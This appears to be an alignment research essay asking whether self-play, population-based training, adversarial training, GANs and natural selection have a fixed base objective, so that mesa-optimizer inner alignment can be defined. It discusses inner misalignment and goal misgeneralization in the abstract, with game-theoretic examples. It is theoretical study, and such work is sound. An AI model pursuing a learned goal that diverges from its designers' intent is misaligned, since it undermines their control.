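The more general wording from 2019, "whatever criterion the base optimizer was using", fits self-play better because each update has a criterion, which is the score against the current version of the agent. But that criterion changes with every update, so a fixed mesa-objective, such as playing paper in rock-paper-scissors, may match it only briefly.

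The criterion also depends on how the programmers choose opponents. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) describes how AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, generated games with its best version so far, while agents in OpenAI's simulated sumo wrestling faced randomly chosen earlier versions. The paper argues that one first has to clarify what the solution of self-play should be.

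Drawing opponents from past versions makes the criterion steadier. After 1,000 versions, one more changes an equally weighted average by about 0.1%, so a fixed mesa-objective could match the criterion fairly well for a long time. But another run of the same code might produce different opponents and hence a different base objective. Hubinger and colleagues contrast the mesa-objective with a base objective that programmers specify directly. In self-play, programmers specify the game and a rule for picking opponents, but training produces the opponents.

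A good objection to all this is that the rules of the game and the reward for a win, which is 1, stay the same throughout self-play. A mesa-optimizer might predict what its opponent will do and choose the move most likely to win. Its mesa-objective, roughly "beat whoever the opponent is", would agree with the criterion at every step, provided its predictions were right.

This shows that a fixed mesa-objective can stay consistent with training. But the objection replaces a function that scores policies with a rule that scores finished games. The definition refers to optimal policies, so it needs a way to rank policies, and the rule alone doesn't rank "always play rock" against "always play paper" when the opponent is unspecified.

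Even if the sequence of criteria converges, the final criterion may not distinguish good policies from bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning* states that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess, where both players see the whole board. This can't be true of every way of improving a policy, since Go contains long cycles of strategies in which each beats the next. But if training did converge, even in rock-paper-scissors, the final opponent would play each move a third of the time, and every policy would score zero against it on average. The criterion would no longer change, but it would count "always play rock" as optimal. The same problem arises at any symmetric equilibrium of a zero-sum game, where any policy that ties with the final opponent is optimal, however badly it would do against other opponents.

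### What "optimal policy" assumes

Reinforcement learning usually defines an optimal policy for a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. *MDPs are not subjective* explains that these probabilities can depend only on the current state and action. An opponent who always follows the same policy can be included in the transition function like any other part of the environment.

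The standard definitions are harder to apply when the opponent learns. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) points out that in the MDP formalism, other agents are part of the environment "and are therefore fixed in their behavior". Littman's alternative, the Markov game, allows several agents to adapt, but the best policy for one agent then generally depends on what the others do. The objective "win the game" therefore doesn't determine an optimal policy until someone specifies the opponents. The same problem applies to the mesa-objective, so even an agent whose mesa-objective was exactly what its designers wanted would have no definite "optimal policy for its mesa-objective" without specified opponents.

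The issue came up briefly in the comments on *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020), which defines outer alignment in terms of perfect training. A footnote explains that in reinforcement learning this means acting on the optimal policy for "the actual MDP that it experiences". The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether this covered only training or deployment as well. He also asked what the "actual MDP" would be if deployment counted, since the world is non-stationary (the way it responds to actions changes over time). Ngo called this a hard question and was willing to accept some handwaving, as long as it was explicit.

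Hubinger answered that the footnote did mean deployment, and agreed that this "gets tricky" because the reward might not be clearly defined for every situation in the world. In such cases, Hubinger conceded, "outer alignment starts breaking down as a concept". Hubinger did not see non-stationarity as the problem, because any changes can count as part of "a more abstract state".

That concession doesn't cover self-play, because the reward function of chess is well defined for every game, whoever is playing. Self-play tests the other part of the answer, the idea that changes can be included in the state.

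### Putting the opponent's learning into the state

Treating the opponent as part of the environment often works mathematically. If the state includes the board position, the opponent's parameters and its learning algorithm's memory, then the opponent's next parameters depend only on this larger state and the players' moves. The larger environment is an ordinary MDP with optimal policies, though they may not be the ones the definition needs.

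A crude model of training against one's last version is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays the agent's previous move. The agent can win every round by playing rock, paper and scissors in rotation, since each move beats the one before. This policy is optimal in the larger environment, with an average payoff of 1, while the equilibrium policy averages 0. By this standard, the ideal agent cycles forever, even though anyone who notices the pattern can beat it every time.

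The larger environment can also reward something that training doesn't. Against the same copying opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round in the long run, one that alternates earns 2.5, and one that always defects earns 1. Cooperating is therefore optimal, but the usual self-play update treats the opponent as fixed and so pushes the agent toward defection. To optimize for the larger environment, the algorithm would have to credit each move with its effect on how the opponent plays in later games. Standard methods usually ignore rewards after the current game ends. The larger environment therefore has an optimal policy, but under a criterion that the base optimizer wasn't using.

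Self-play against an exact, up-to-date copy is the worst case. The opponent shares the agent's parameters, so changing the agent's policy also changes the opponent's. Each game still has an expected payoff of zero, and so does the whole training run, whatever the agent learns. Enlarging the state therefore doesn't solve the original problem, because entire courses of learning now have the same expected payoff, as single policies did before.

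If we consider only deployment, as Hubinger's answer suggests, and the opponents are people with settled habits, the MDP is well defined, but its optimal policy is to exploit those particular people. That means always playing paper in a crowd that favors rock, and always playing rock in a crowd that favors scissors. In the maze with red doors, by contrast, going to the door is optimal whatever its color. No rock-paper-scissors policy is optimal against every crowd, so testing the agent more widely doesn't reveal which policy it should have learned.

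### Two objectives in one training run

Another difficulty, besides the changing opponent, is that some training setups stack one selection process on top of another, so more than one criterion could be the base objective.

The best example is *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), in which Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each player takes 4,500 actions in that time. A baseline agent rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, because a single result gives so little information about which of those actions helped.

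The researchers therefore gave each agent its own internal reward. The game awards points for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, which sends that opponent back to base. Each agent had a table w with 13 entries, giving the value of each type of event. Gradient descent trained the agent's network on the expected total:

J_inner = E[Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ)]

Here ρₜ stands for the points the agent receives at time t. A slower process acted on the whole population of 30 agents and selected for something else:

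J_outer = P(the agent's team wins)

This process periodically compared pairs of agents, using ratings from their training matches. If one agent seemed too weak against the other, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, reward table and training settings. Most of the copied settings and table entries then each had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. The final agents won more often than strong human players. Agents trained by self-play on the game's default points stayed below that level.

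Early in training, the agents' internal rewards gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. Agents also defended their home base more often toward the end, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

It isn't clear which of the two is the base objective. Gradient descent selected between possible networks by their internal reward, which suggests that J_inner is the base objective. (This is a simplification, since gradient descent also trained the networks on side tasks such as predicting rewards.) But programmers are supposed to specify the base objective, and no programmer chose the final tables.

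Hubinger and colleagues call a process that tunes another optimizer a meta-optimizer. The population process seems to have been both a meta-optimizer and a base optimizer. It adjusted reward tables and learning rates, as a meta-optimizer does, but it also copied whole networks from stronger agents to weaker ones, so it selected directly between trained systems, as a base optimizer does.

The choice of base objective affects how one would diagnose a failure. For example, an agent might keep tagging opponents when running for the flag would win the match, and its reward table might give a large reward for tags. If J_inner is the base objective, the agent may be perfectly inner aligned. The problem is then one of outer alignment, and one might fix it by changing the rewards in the table. If J_outer is the base objective, the same agent is inner misaligned, and one might instead examine what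 the network learned.

The table isn't a mesa-objective in either case, because it belongs to the training process and the network doesn't have to use the table's values to guide a search. The network receives its latest reward as an input, so it could use those values in some way. But Jaderberg and colleagues studied what the networks represent about the game, such as who holds the flag, which doesn't show whether the networks pursue a goal by internal search.

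Another commenter on Hubinger's post suggested treating the human designer as the base optimizer of the whole system, with gradient descent and the network as lower levels. Hubinger accepted this as a valid view but didn't find it helpful, since gradient descent isn't really an agent. The view has some appeal for Capture the Flag, which would have four levels: the designers, the population process, gradient descent and any search inside the network. One could ask separately whether the objectives of each neighboring pair match, which would at least stop people from using one name for two different mismatches.

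It wouldn't supply a fixed objective, though, because J_outer also depends on the population. An agent's chance of winning depends on its teammates and opponents, who come from the same 30 agents, with a preference for players of similar skill. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the training as "joint maximisation" of the two objectives for all the agents. But every match has one winning team and one losing team, with ties broken at random, so the average chance of winning over all players in all matches is exactly ½ throughout training, however much the agents improve.

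## Which fixed standard could stand in for the missing base objective?

Self-play doesn't supply a fixed function that ranks policies, but we could choose one and treat it as the base objective. A mesa-optimizer would then be inner aligned if the policy that best serves its mesa-objective also scores well on the chosen function. Several choices are reasonable, and the same agent can be inner aligned under one and misaligned under another.

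### An example in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a program has learned rock-paper-scissors by self-play. Its final version plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Averaged over the whole run, its versions played rock and paper a quarter of the time each, and scissors half the time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The last column gives each policy's payoff against the opponent that does best against it.

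| Policy | Against the final version | Against the past average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | +0.25 | −1 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Equal mix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The final version's own mix | 0 | +0.06 | −0.25 |

Suppose the program is a mesa-optimizer whose mesa-objective is to show paper. Always playing paper is the best possible policy against the final version, so the program is inner aligned by that standard, but it is the worst possible policy against the past average. A mesa-objective of showing rock is optimal against the past average and breaks even against the final version. By the worst-case standard, both mesa-objectives are as bad as possible, and only the equal mix of rock, paper and scissors is optimal.

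### Payoff against the opponents from training

The first standard is u(π, π_T), the payoff of policy π against π_T, the last opponent in training. This was the criterion for the last update, so it could arguably count as the base objective. But it depends on when training stopped. In rock-paper-scissors, a little more training would make the final version play more paper, and eventually scissors would become the best reply. The agent could therefore go from aligned to misaligned without any change in its mesa-objective. The stopping point wouldn't matter in a transitive game, because every opponent gives the same ranking of policies.

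Averaging over all the past opponents gives a steadier standard:

(1/T) × [u(π, π₁) + u(π, π₂) + … + u(π, π_T)]

Fictitious play uses average performance against all past opponents, and Balduzzi and colleagues tested a version of this criterion for learned agents. But the average still depends on the particular training run, and it gives weak early opponents as much weight as strong later ones. A chess program that always tries for a four-move checkmate might score fairly well by this standard if the early opponents kept losing to it.

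The standard can also become less informative as training continues. For example, the average play of low-regret learners in rock-paper-scissors approaches the equal mix, against which every policy scores zero. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, point out that averages can converge even when the players' behavior is periodic or chaotic. Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018), in *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, compare this kind of convergence to the claim that the moon converges to the earth, when it actually circles the earth.

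### Worst-case payoff

We can avoid the history of training altogether by judging a policy against its most damaging opponent:

w(π) = the minimum of u(π, π′) over all opponents π′

A policy's exploitability is the value of the game (the payoff at equilibrium) minus w(π). The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, so always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the final version's mix has 0.25, and the equal mix has 0. Researchers often compute exploitability for a pair of policies. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, averages what each player could gain by switching to a best response. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the sum of those gains. Both measures are zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

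By this standard, an agent is inner aligned if pursuing its mesa-objective perfectly would make it hard to exploit. The function w is fixed and ranks individual policies, as the definition requires.

Some training really does optimize a function of this kind. Suppose player 1 controls x and wants to lower a loss ℓ(x, y), while player 2 controls y and wants to raise it. Suppose also that player 2 finds its best response, y*(x), before every step that player 1 takes. Player 1's loss is then always

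f(x) = ℓ(x, y*(x)) = the maximum of ℓ(x, y) over all y

The function f depends only on x. Player 1 follows the slope of f even though it computes its gradient as if y were fixed and y will change in response. This is because y* is already at a maximum, where a small change in y has no first-order effect on ℓ. This is a case of Danskin's theorem, which holds when the loss is smooth and there is a single best response.

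For example, let ℓ = xy − ½y². The best response is y = x, so f(x) = ½x². Player 1's slope with y held fixed is y, which equals x, the slope of f. With a step size of 0.1, x shrinks by 10% a step. If both players instead take small steps at the same time, the game fails the symmetry test, because their effects on each other's slopes are +1 and −1. So whether training on the same game has a single objective can depend on how thoroughly the opponent responds.

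When several best responses tie, training against only one of them can make a policy more exploitable. Suppose a policy plays rock 5/12 of the time, paper 3/12 and scissors 4/12. An opponent can gain 1/12 per game with either rock or paper. If the policy trains only against paper, it shifts weight from rock to scissors. A shift of 1/12 stops paper from winning, but rock now gains 2/12, so exploitability has doubled. Training against an equal mixture of rock and paper would have shifted weight from rock to paper instead, and a shift of 1/12 would have made all three moves equally likely. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same flaw in neural network training, along with a 2023 method that combines the gradients from several worst cases.

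### Robust image classifiers

The clearest practical example comes from image recognition. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to minimize

ρ(θ) = E[the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed changes δ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and L is the network's loss. For each image, an attack algorithm searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the network trains on the altered image. In the experiments on handwritten digits, the attack took 40 gradient steps and could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

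The altered images change throughout training because the attack depends on the current network. But the data, the loss and the set of allowed changes are all fixed, so ρ doesn't change, and this adversarial training has an ordinary base objective. The attack also carries no information over from one use to the next, so it doesn't learn as a self-play opponent does.

Danskin's theorem didn't strictly apply, because the networks weren't smooth and the attack found only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments to test whether training minimizes ρ. Attacks on the same image from 100,000 random starting points ended at similar losses, and the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. The resulting network labeled 89% of digits correctly under the strongest attack they tried, while a normally trained network's accuracy dropped from 99% to 6% under a much weaker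 attack. On small color photographs, the robust network labeled only 46% correctly under attack. This is good evidence that training lowered the loss under gradient-based attacks, though the attacks could still have missed a rare, much worse change to an image.

A poor attack can make the training direction useless. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with a single neuron whose loss is max(θx, 0)², where the attack can choose any x between −1 and 1. If θ = 1, the worst input is x = 1, with a loss of 1. But an attack that gets stuck at x = 0, where the loss has zero slope in x, gives the network a gradient of zero, and training stops.

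Weak attacks can also produce something that looks like goal misgeneralization. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against an attack that took a single large step, the networks learned to resist that attack but had no robustness against the stronger one. They did well on the loss computed in training but badly on ρ. If ρ is the base objective, the networks learned the wrong thing, but if the base objective is the loss under the one-step attack, they learned what training rewarded and the designers chose the wrong attack.

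### Generative adversarial networks

In a generative adversarial network, the generator turns random noise into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that an image x is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

V = E[log D(x)] over real images + E[log(1 − D(x))] over generated images

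For any fixed generator, the best discriminator is

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of x among real and generated images. If an image is three times as likely to occur in the data as in the generator's output, the best estimate is 75%. Putting D* back into V gives

−log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. A generator that always faced the best discriminator would be minimizing the divergence between its output and the data. This is a fixed function, and its minimum is a perfect imitation of the data.

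Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training converges to this minimum if the discriminator reaches its best response at every step and each update improves the generator's distribution directly. Neither condition holds in practice. Their experiments gave the discriminator one update per generator update, because training it fully each time would have taken too much computation and led to overfitting. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states that the convergence results don't apply to deep networks, whose updates change parameters rather than distributions. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) explains that with an imperfect discriminator, V is only a lower bound on the divergence, so lowering V doesn't guarantee that the divergence falls. If the generator trains too much between discriminator updates, it may also collapse and produce nearly the same image from many different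 noise inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested a different loss for the generator, because early in training the discriminator rejects generated images so confidently that the original loss gives almost no gradient. The alternative has the same fixed point and gives a stronger gradient, but a generator that uses it no longer minimizes V. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) still limits the divergence result to the ideal case of an optimal discriminator, and that limit seems right.

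### Exploitability in self-play

Self-play is much further from this ideal because its opponent is a copy of the current agent, which may be far from a best response. In the disc game, an agent's exploitability is proportional to its distance from the center. Self-play with a step size of 0.1 increases that distance by about half a percent per step, so training makes the agent steadily more exploitable. We can still judge the agent by its exploitability, but it would be odd to say that training selected it for low exploitability. High exploitability might show only that training was selecting for something else.

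Exploitability is also hard to measure. *NashDreamer* (2026) computes it exactly for small games such as Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, by calculating each player's best response over the whole game tree. This is impossible for a game the size of Go. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) instead freezes the agent and trains an opponent to beat it, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. That gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might exist.

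Even a perfect exploitability score may not be what the designers want. In rock-paper-scissors, the equal mix cannot be exploited, but it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Outside two-player zero-sum games, the worst case is also often too pessimistic. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most damaging opponent always defects, and the best reply is to defect too, so the standard favors defection even in a population of agents that would all reward cooperation. But for two-player zero-sum games, exploitability is probably the best substitute, because it is fixed, applies to a single agent and protects against opponents that training never produced.

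### Equilibrium

Another possible standard is that a well-trained agent plays its part in the game's equilibrium. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) comes close to this when it discusses a proposal to train agents together in an environment that rewards cooperation, honesty and acceptance of human correction, much as evolution made people fairly cooperative. Here Hubinger takes inner alignment to mean that training leads agents to behave optimally for their environment and doesn't leave them in one of the "potentially perverse equilibria" that might also exist. Whether the optimal behavior is what we want is a question of outer alignment, which Hubinger also considers difficult because it's hard to predict how complex multi-agent environments behave in the limit. For example, agents might learn to cooperate with each other but not with us.

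This reading allows for the possibility that training may have several end points. But it needs a definition of "optimal behavior", which is hard to give when an agent's best policy depends on what the other agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. If optimal behavior means what is best for the players together, which is to cooperate, then training that reached the equilibrium would count as an inner alignment failure, even though each player had learned its best response. If it means the equilibrium, the same agents are inner aligned and the problem is one of outer alignment.

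In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium standard adds little to the previous one, since the policies that can form an equilibrium are exactly those with zero exploitability. Other games may have many equilibria with very different results. Suppose two drivers each score 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. This game has three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random and score ½ on average. The third might reasonably count as perverse. An agent whose mesa-objective is to keep left is aligned with one equilibrium and dangerously misaligned with another. Someone has to choose an equilibrium, and Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, see no principled way to do so that is also computationally feasible.

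### The impossibility theorem

Learning may not settle the matter by leading to an equilibrium. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some games no learning rule in a broad class can converge to equilibria in a certain strong sense. The class consists of deterministic rules under which the players' next strategies depend continuously on their current ones, and players at an equilibrium stay there. Convergence here means that there is a continuous function V of the players' joint strategy that falls whenever the players aren't at an equilibrium and has a single value on each connected set of equilibria.

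The proof uses a two-player game with three strategies per player, in which the equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all joint strategies has no holes, so one can stretch a sheet across the loop, like the film in a soap-bubble wand. If V existed, learning would carry every point of the sheet into a thin tube around the loop. The edge of the sheet wouldn't move, because it consists of equilibria. The sheet would then span the loop while lying entirely inside the tube, which is impossible because the tube is a ring with a hole in the middle.

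The theorem depends on a degenerate game, one whose payoffs contain exact numerical coincidences, and almost all games are nondegenerate. In nondegenerate games, a trivial rule that picks one equilibrium and moves straight toward it converges. But the rule requires knowing an equilibrium in advance, and finding one is computationally hard in general. Milionis and colleagues extend the result to approximate equilibria and to a range of games, but only by assuming that players also stay put at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem also doesn't cover learning with randomness. Players who jumped to random strategies would eventually land near an equilibrium, though it could take exponentially long. Neural network training is random in many ways, so the theorem doesn't rule out convergence there.

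Biggar and colleagues conclude that the real obstacle is probably computation. They conjecture that if each step of a convergent learning rule were easy to compute in every game, finding Nash equilibria would be easy too, which complexity theorists consider unlikely. They prove this for two families of convergent rules and explain why the general conjecture may be hard to prove.

None of this prevents convergence in two-player zero-sum games, where several known algorithms provably reach equilibrium. In other games, it means that an agent's failure to reach equilibrium isn't by itself evidence that the agent learned the wrong goal. When ordinary training gets stuck, the base objective still measures how good the result is, but checking for equilibrium only shows whether the players reached it, unless we add a measure such as how much each player could gain by switching strategies.

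### The performance of a population

In a purely cyclic game no single agent is best, so Balduzzi and colleagues propose to measure whole populations. To compare populations P and Q, imagine a game in which one side picks an agent from P, the other picks one from Q, and the two agents play. The relative performance of P is its average payoff when both sides choose their agents optimally:

v(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ qⱼ φ(i, j)

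Here p and q are the equilibrium probabilities of picking each agent, and φ(i, j) is agent i's payoff against agent j.

Let Q contain rock, paper and scissors. A population with only rock scores −1, because the other side always picks paper. A population with rock and paper scores −⅓ by picking rock a third of the time and paper the rest. Adding scissors raises the score to 0. A self-play run that passes through rock, paper and scissors therefore makes progress if we keep all three agents, even though each has an exploitability of 1. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding agents never lowers a population's performance against any other population. In a transitive game, the measure compares the best agent on each side.

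Inner alignment is a strange property under this standard because it depends on the other agents in the population. A mesa-objective of showing scissors is very useful in a population that has only rock and paper players, but useless if there is already a scissors player, even though the agent itself is the same. One could call the population as a whole aligned or misaligned, but designers often deploy a single agent.

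The measure also needs a second population for comparison. If Q contains every possible agent, v(P, Q) is the worst-case payoff of the best mixture of agents in P, so the measure reduces to the exploitability of a mixture and has the same limitation. In the disc game, suppose three agents near the center beat each other narrowly in a cycle, and three near the rim beat each other decisively in a cycle. Either trio can be mixed so that it ties with everyone, so their relative performance is zero, yet the trio near the rim would do much better against a predictable opponent. Similarly, if a game lets any player force a tie, a population with one agent that always does so never scores below zero, no matter how much of the game the population has failed to learn.

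Balduzzi and colleagues therefore also measure a population's diversity by how strongly the agents in its equilibrium mixture beat one another. Diversity is ⅓ for ordinary rock, paper and scissors, and 1/30 for a version with payoffs a tenth as large. If one agent beats all the others, diversity is zero. The measure makes sense as a guide for finding new strategies, but a high score doesn't mean any particular agent is good.

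### Where the training process leads

We could look for a standard in the training process itself instead of imposing one from outside. Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose treating the set of states that learning eventually approaches as the outcome of the game.

To define this set, they imagine Alice simulating the learning process on a computer that makes small rounding errors. Bob controls the errors and wants to convince Alice that the process has returned to its starting point. If he can do this however accurate the computer is, the starting point is chain recurrent. Every equilibrium at which learning stops is chain recurrent, and so is every point on a repeating cycle. Some points to which the process never exactly returns are also chain recurrent, because Bob can make up the difference with arbitrarily small errors.

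Charles Conley proved in 1978 that every continuous flow (a deterministic process in continuous time) on a compact space has what is now called a complete Lyapunov function. The set of all mixed strategies in a finite game is one such space. The function decreases along the flow except at chain recurrent points, and it is constant on each connected piece of the chain recurrent set. Papadimitriou and Piliouras take this to mean that "every game is a 'potential' game" once we replace equilibria with chain recurrent sets.

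In potential games, this nearly supplies the missing base objective. Under the replicator dynamic, the chain recurrent points of such a game are exactly the points where learning stops, and the game's potential rises everywhere else. But these games already had a single objective, so this doesn't show that the missing one can be supplied for all of self-play.

This result doesn't give us a useful base objective for rock-paper-scissors. Papadimitriou and Piliouras prove that under the replicator dynamic, every state of a zero-sum game is chain recurrent if the game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy. Almost every path keeps returning close to its start, and tiny errors are enough to move from one path to the next, so play can get from any state to any other. The whole space is one connected piece, and Conley's function is therefore constant. If we used it as the base objective, every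 policy would be optimal and every mesa-optimizer would be inner aligned. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) suggests that a good solution concept should exist in every game, attract almost all starting points and be efficient to compute. It acknowledges that the set of all strategies meets these requirements but isn't very enlightening. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) confirms that this is the set we get for games like rock-paper-scissors.

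The function can be constant even when another quantity falls during training. Conley's example is a square in which every interior point moves straight down and every point on the edge stays still, so height falls until the motion stops. But small errors can carry a point around the edge and back to the top, which makes every point chain recurrent. Papadimitriou and Piliouras compare this to snakes and ladders, and show that it can't happen in potential games under the replicator dynamic.

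Even where Conley's function varies, it isn't unique. Suppose training moves every point (x, y) of a disc straight toward the center. Both x² + y² and x² + 10y² decrease all the way there, but (0, ½) ranks better than (1, 0) under the first function and worse under the second. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either function, so it doesn't determine a ranking of policies. In a game with two separate players, the function scores their joint state, so neither player has a score of its own.

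Some researchers have found the general approach useful for evaluation. *α-Rank* (2019) ranks agents by how long an evolutionary process spends with each strategy, and uses Conley's theorem to motivate the ranking. In a game where two people want to go out together but prefer different events, this process spends half its time at each of the two matching outcomes and almost none at the others. This is a sensible description of where the process goes, but it doesn't establish which outcome the players should have reached.

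Under Conley's theorem, every flow on a compact space has a complete Lyapunov function, whatever the training is for. If we reversed every reward so that agents learned to lose, the new process would have one too. The existence of a complete Lyapunov function is therefore no evidence that training selects for anything we would recognize as a goal.

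## Does natural selection have a base objective?

The best-known example of inner misalignment comes from biology. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimizer that selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness. An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is roughly how well it passes on its genes, through its own offspring or by helping relatives who share them. Most organisms, such as plants, only follow heuristics that worked in the past. Humans also search for ways to reach their goals, which makes their brains mesa-optimizers, but people rarely care how common their genes are. Some decide not to have children, which scores poorly on evolution's objective.

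According to a footnote, the real situation is more complicated, and the analogy probably won't survive intense scrutiny and serves only to explain the concepts and, to some extent, as an existence proof. Others have relied on it more heavily. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the usual argument that alignment doesn't happen by default, because in the one known case of a process that created general intelligence, the resulting minds didn't adopt the target of that process.

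This argument assumes that evolution had a fixed objective. But organisms compete with others that are also evolving, so natural selection may lack one for the same reason that self-play does.

### Success depends on the rest of the population

Selection is frequency dependent when a trait's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. Kaj Sotala's forum post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* gives an example from a textbook. In a population of fruit bushes, a plant that grows a trunk shades its neighbors and gets more of the water and nutrients, so trees spread. Once every plant is a tree, they shade each other, and each still grows a trunk with energy it could have used for fruit. The average plant then has fewer offspring than the average bush did. Self-play in the prisoner's dilemma leaves everyone worse off in the same way.

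Frequency dependence can also produce cycles. *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* (Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004) describes three mating strategies in the side-blotched lizard. Territorial lizards beat mate-guarders, mate-guarders beat sneakers, and sneakers beat territorial lizards, in each case when the losing strategy is common. As in rock-paper-scissors, no single quantity rises as one strategy replaces another.

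### The condition for an optimum

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, worked out exactly when selection maximizes something. They write fitness as ρ(X, E), where X is a type's strategy (its heritable traits) and E is its environment, meaning everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of its species. Fitness here is the long-run average growth rate that a small population of type X would have in environment E. A rare mutant can spread if its ρ is positive, but not if it is negative.

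An established population helps create its own environment, which we can write as E(X). If the population neither dies out nor grows forever, its long-run growth rate is zero:

ρ(X, E(X)) = 0

This holds for every established type, however well adapted, just as every agent in a symmetric zero-sum game averages zero against its own copy. So selection can't be maximizing a type's fitness in its own environment.

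Another quantity may still rise even if fitness does not. In one of their examples, birds compete for a limited number of nest sites. Suppose a lottery assigns 100 sites each spring, and birds without a site are lost from the population. Each breeding bird raises 3 young, and half of the breeders and their young survive the winter. (The model ignores sex, so one bird breeds alone.) The population settles at 200 birds each spring. If a mutant type raises 4 young, its numbers at first grow by 25% a year. Once all the birds are of the new type, 250 of them compete for the 100 sites, and growth is back to zero. Fitness is then the same as before the mutation, although the number of young per nest has risen from 3 to 4.

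Metz and colleagues call a function ψ of the strategy an optimization principle if evolution maximizes ψ whatever constraints limit the available strategies. They prove that one exists if and only if there are functions ψ and ϕ such that

sign ρ(X, E) = sign[ψ(X) + ϕ(E)]

for every environment the evolving population could produce. (This ϕ is unrelated to the payoff φ(v, w) in self-play.) The sign is positive, zero or negative, and it's all that matters for whether a type can spread. The condition requires one number for the quality of a strategy and one for the quality of an environment, and a type grows when the two add up to more than zero. For the birds, ψ is the logarithm of 50 × (1 + young per nest), and ϕ is minus the logarithm of the number of birds competing for sites.

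When the condition holds, each successful mutant raises ψ and makes the environment worse as measured by ϕ. Selection therefore ends with the best available type living in the worst environment any of them could create.

### Three models of a disease

In a set of slides on the same work, Metz and colleagues apply the condition to a disease. Let S be the density of susceptible hosts and I the density of infected ones:

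dS/dt = (b − d − βI)S

dI/dt = (βS − α − d)I

Here b is the birth rate, β measures how easily the disease spreads, α is the extra death rate it causes, and d is the death rate from everything else. A strain's strategy is its pair of values (α, β). An infected host infects others at rate βS and survives for 1/(α + d) on average, so it causes R = βS/(α + d) new infections. A strain can invade if R is above 1.

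The three models differ only in how crowding raises the death rate. In the first, d = d₀ + κS, where d₀ and κ are constants. Every strain then does better when there are more susceptible hosts. An established strain reduces S to the level at which its own R is 1:

S* = (α + d₀)/(β − κ)

The strain with the lowest S* wins, because it leaves too few susceptible hosts for the others. Selection therefore maximizes (β − κ)/(α + d₀).

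In the second model, d = d₀ + κS². As S increases, R rises and then falls, because infected hosts in a crowded population die before they can infect many others. R peaks at S = √((α + d₀)/κ), which differs between strains. A denser population can therefore be better for one strain and worse for another, so no single scale of environmental quality applies to both.

In the third model, d = d₀ + κ(S + I), so infected hosts add to the crowding too. A strain's success depends on both S and I, and each density affects some strains more than others. One number can't summarize the environment, so this model has no optimization principle either.

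We can see the difference by following two strains through all three models. Suppose κ = 1, d₀ = 1 and b = 20. A mild strain has α = 1 and β = 3, and a severe strain has α = 14 and β = 8.

| Deaths from crowding | R of the mild strain where the severe one is established | R of the severe strain where the mild one is established | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| κS | 1.55 | 0.50 | The mild strain replaces the severe one |
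| κS² | 0.82 | 0.50 | Neither can invade the other |
| κ(S + I) | 1.16 | 1.09 | Each can invade the other |

In the second model, each strain would need a lower ψ than the other, and in the third, each would need a higher one. Both are impossible, so no fixed ranking explains the results.

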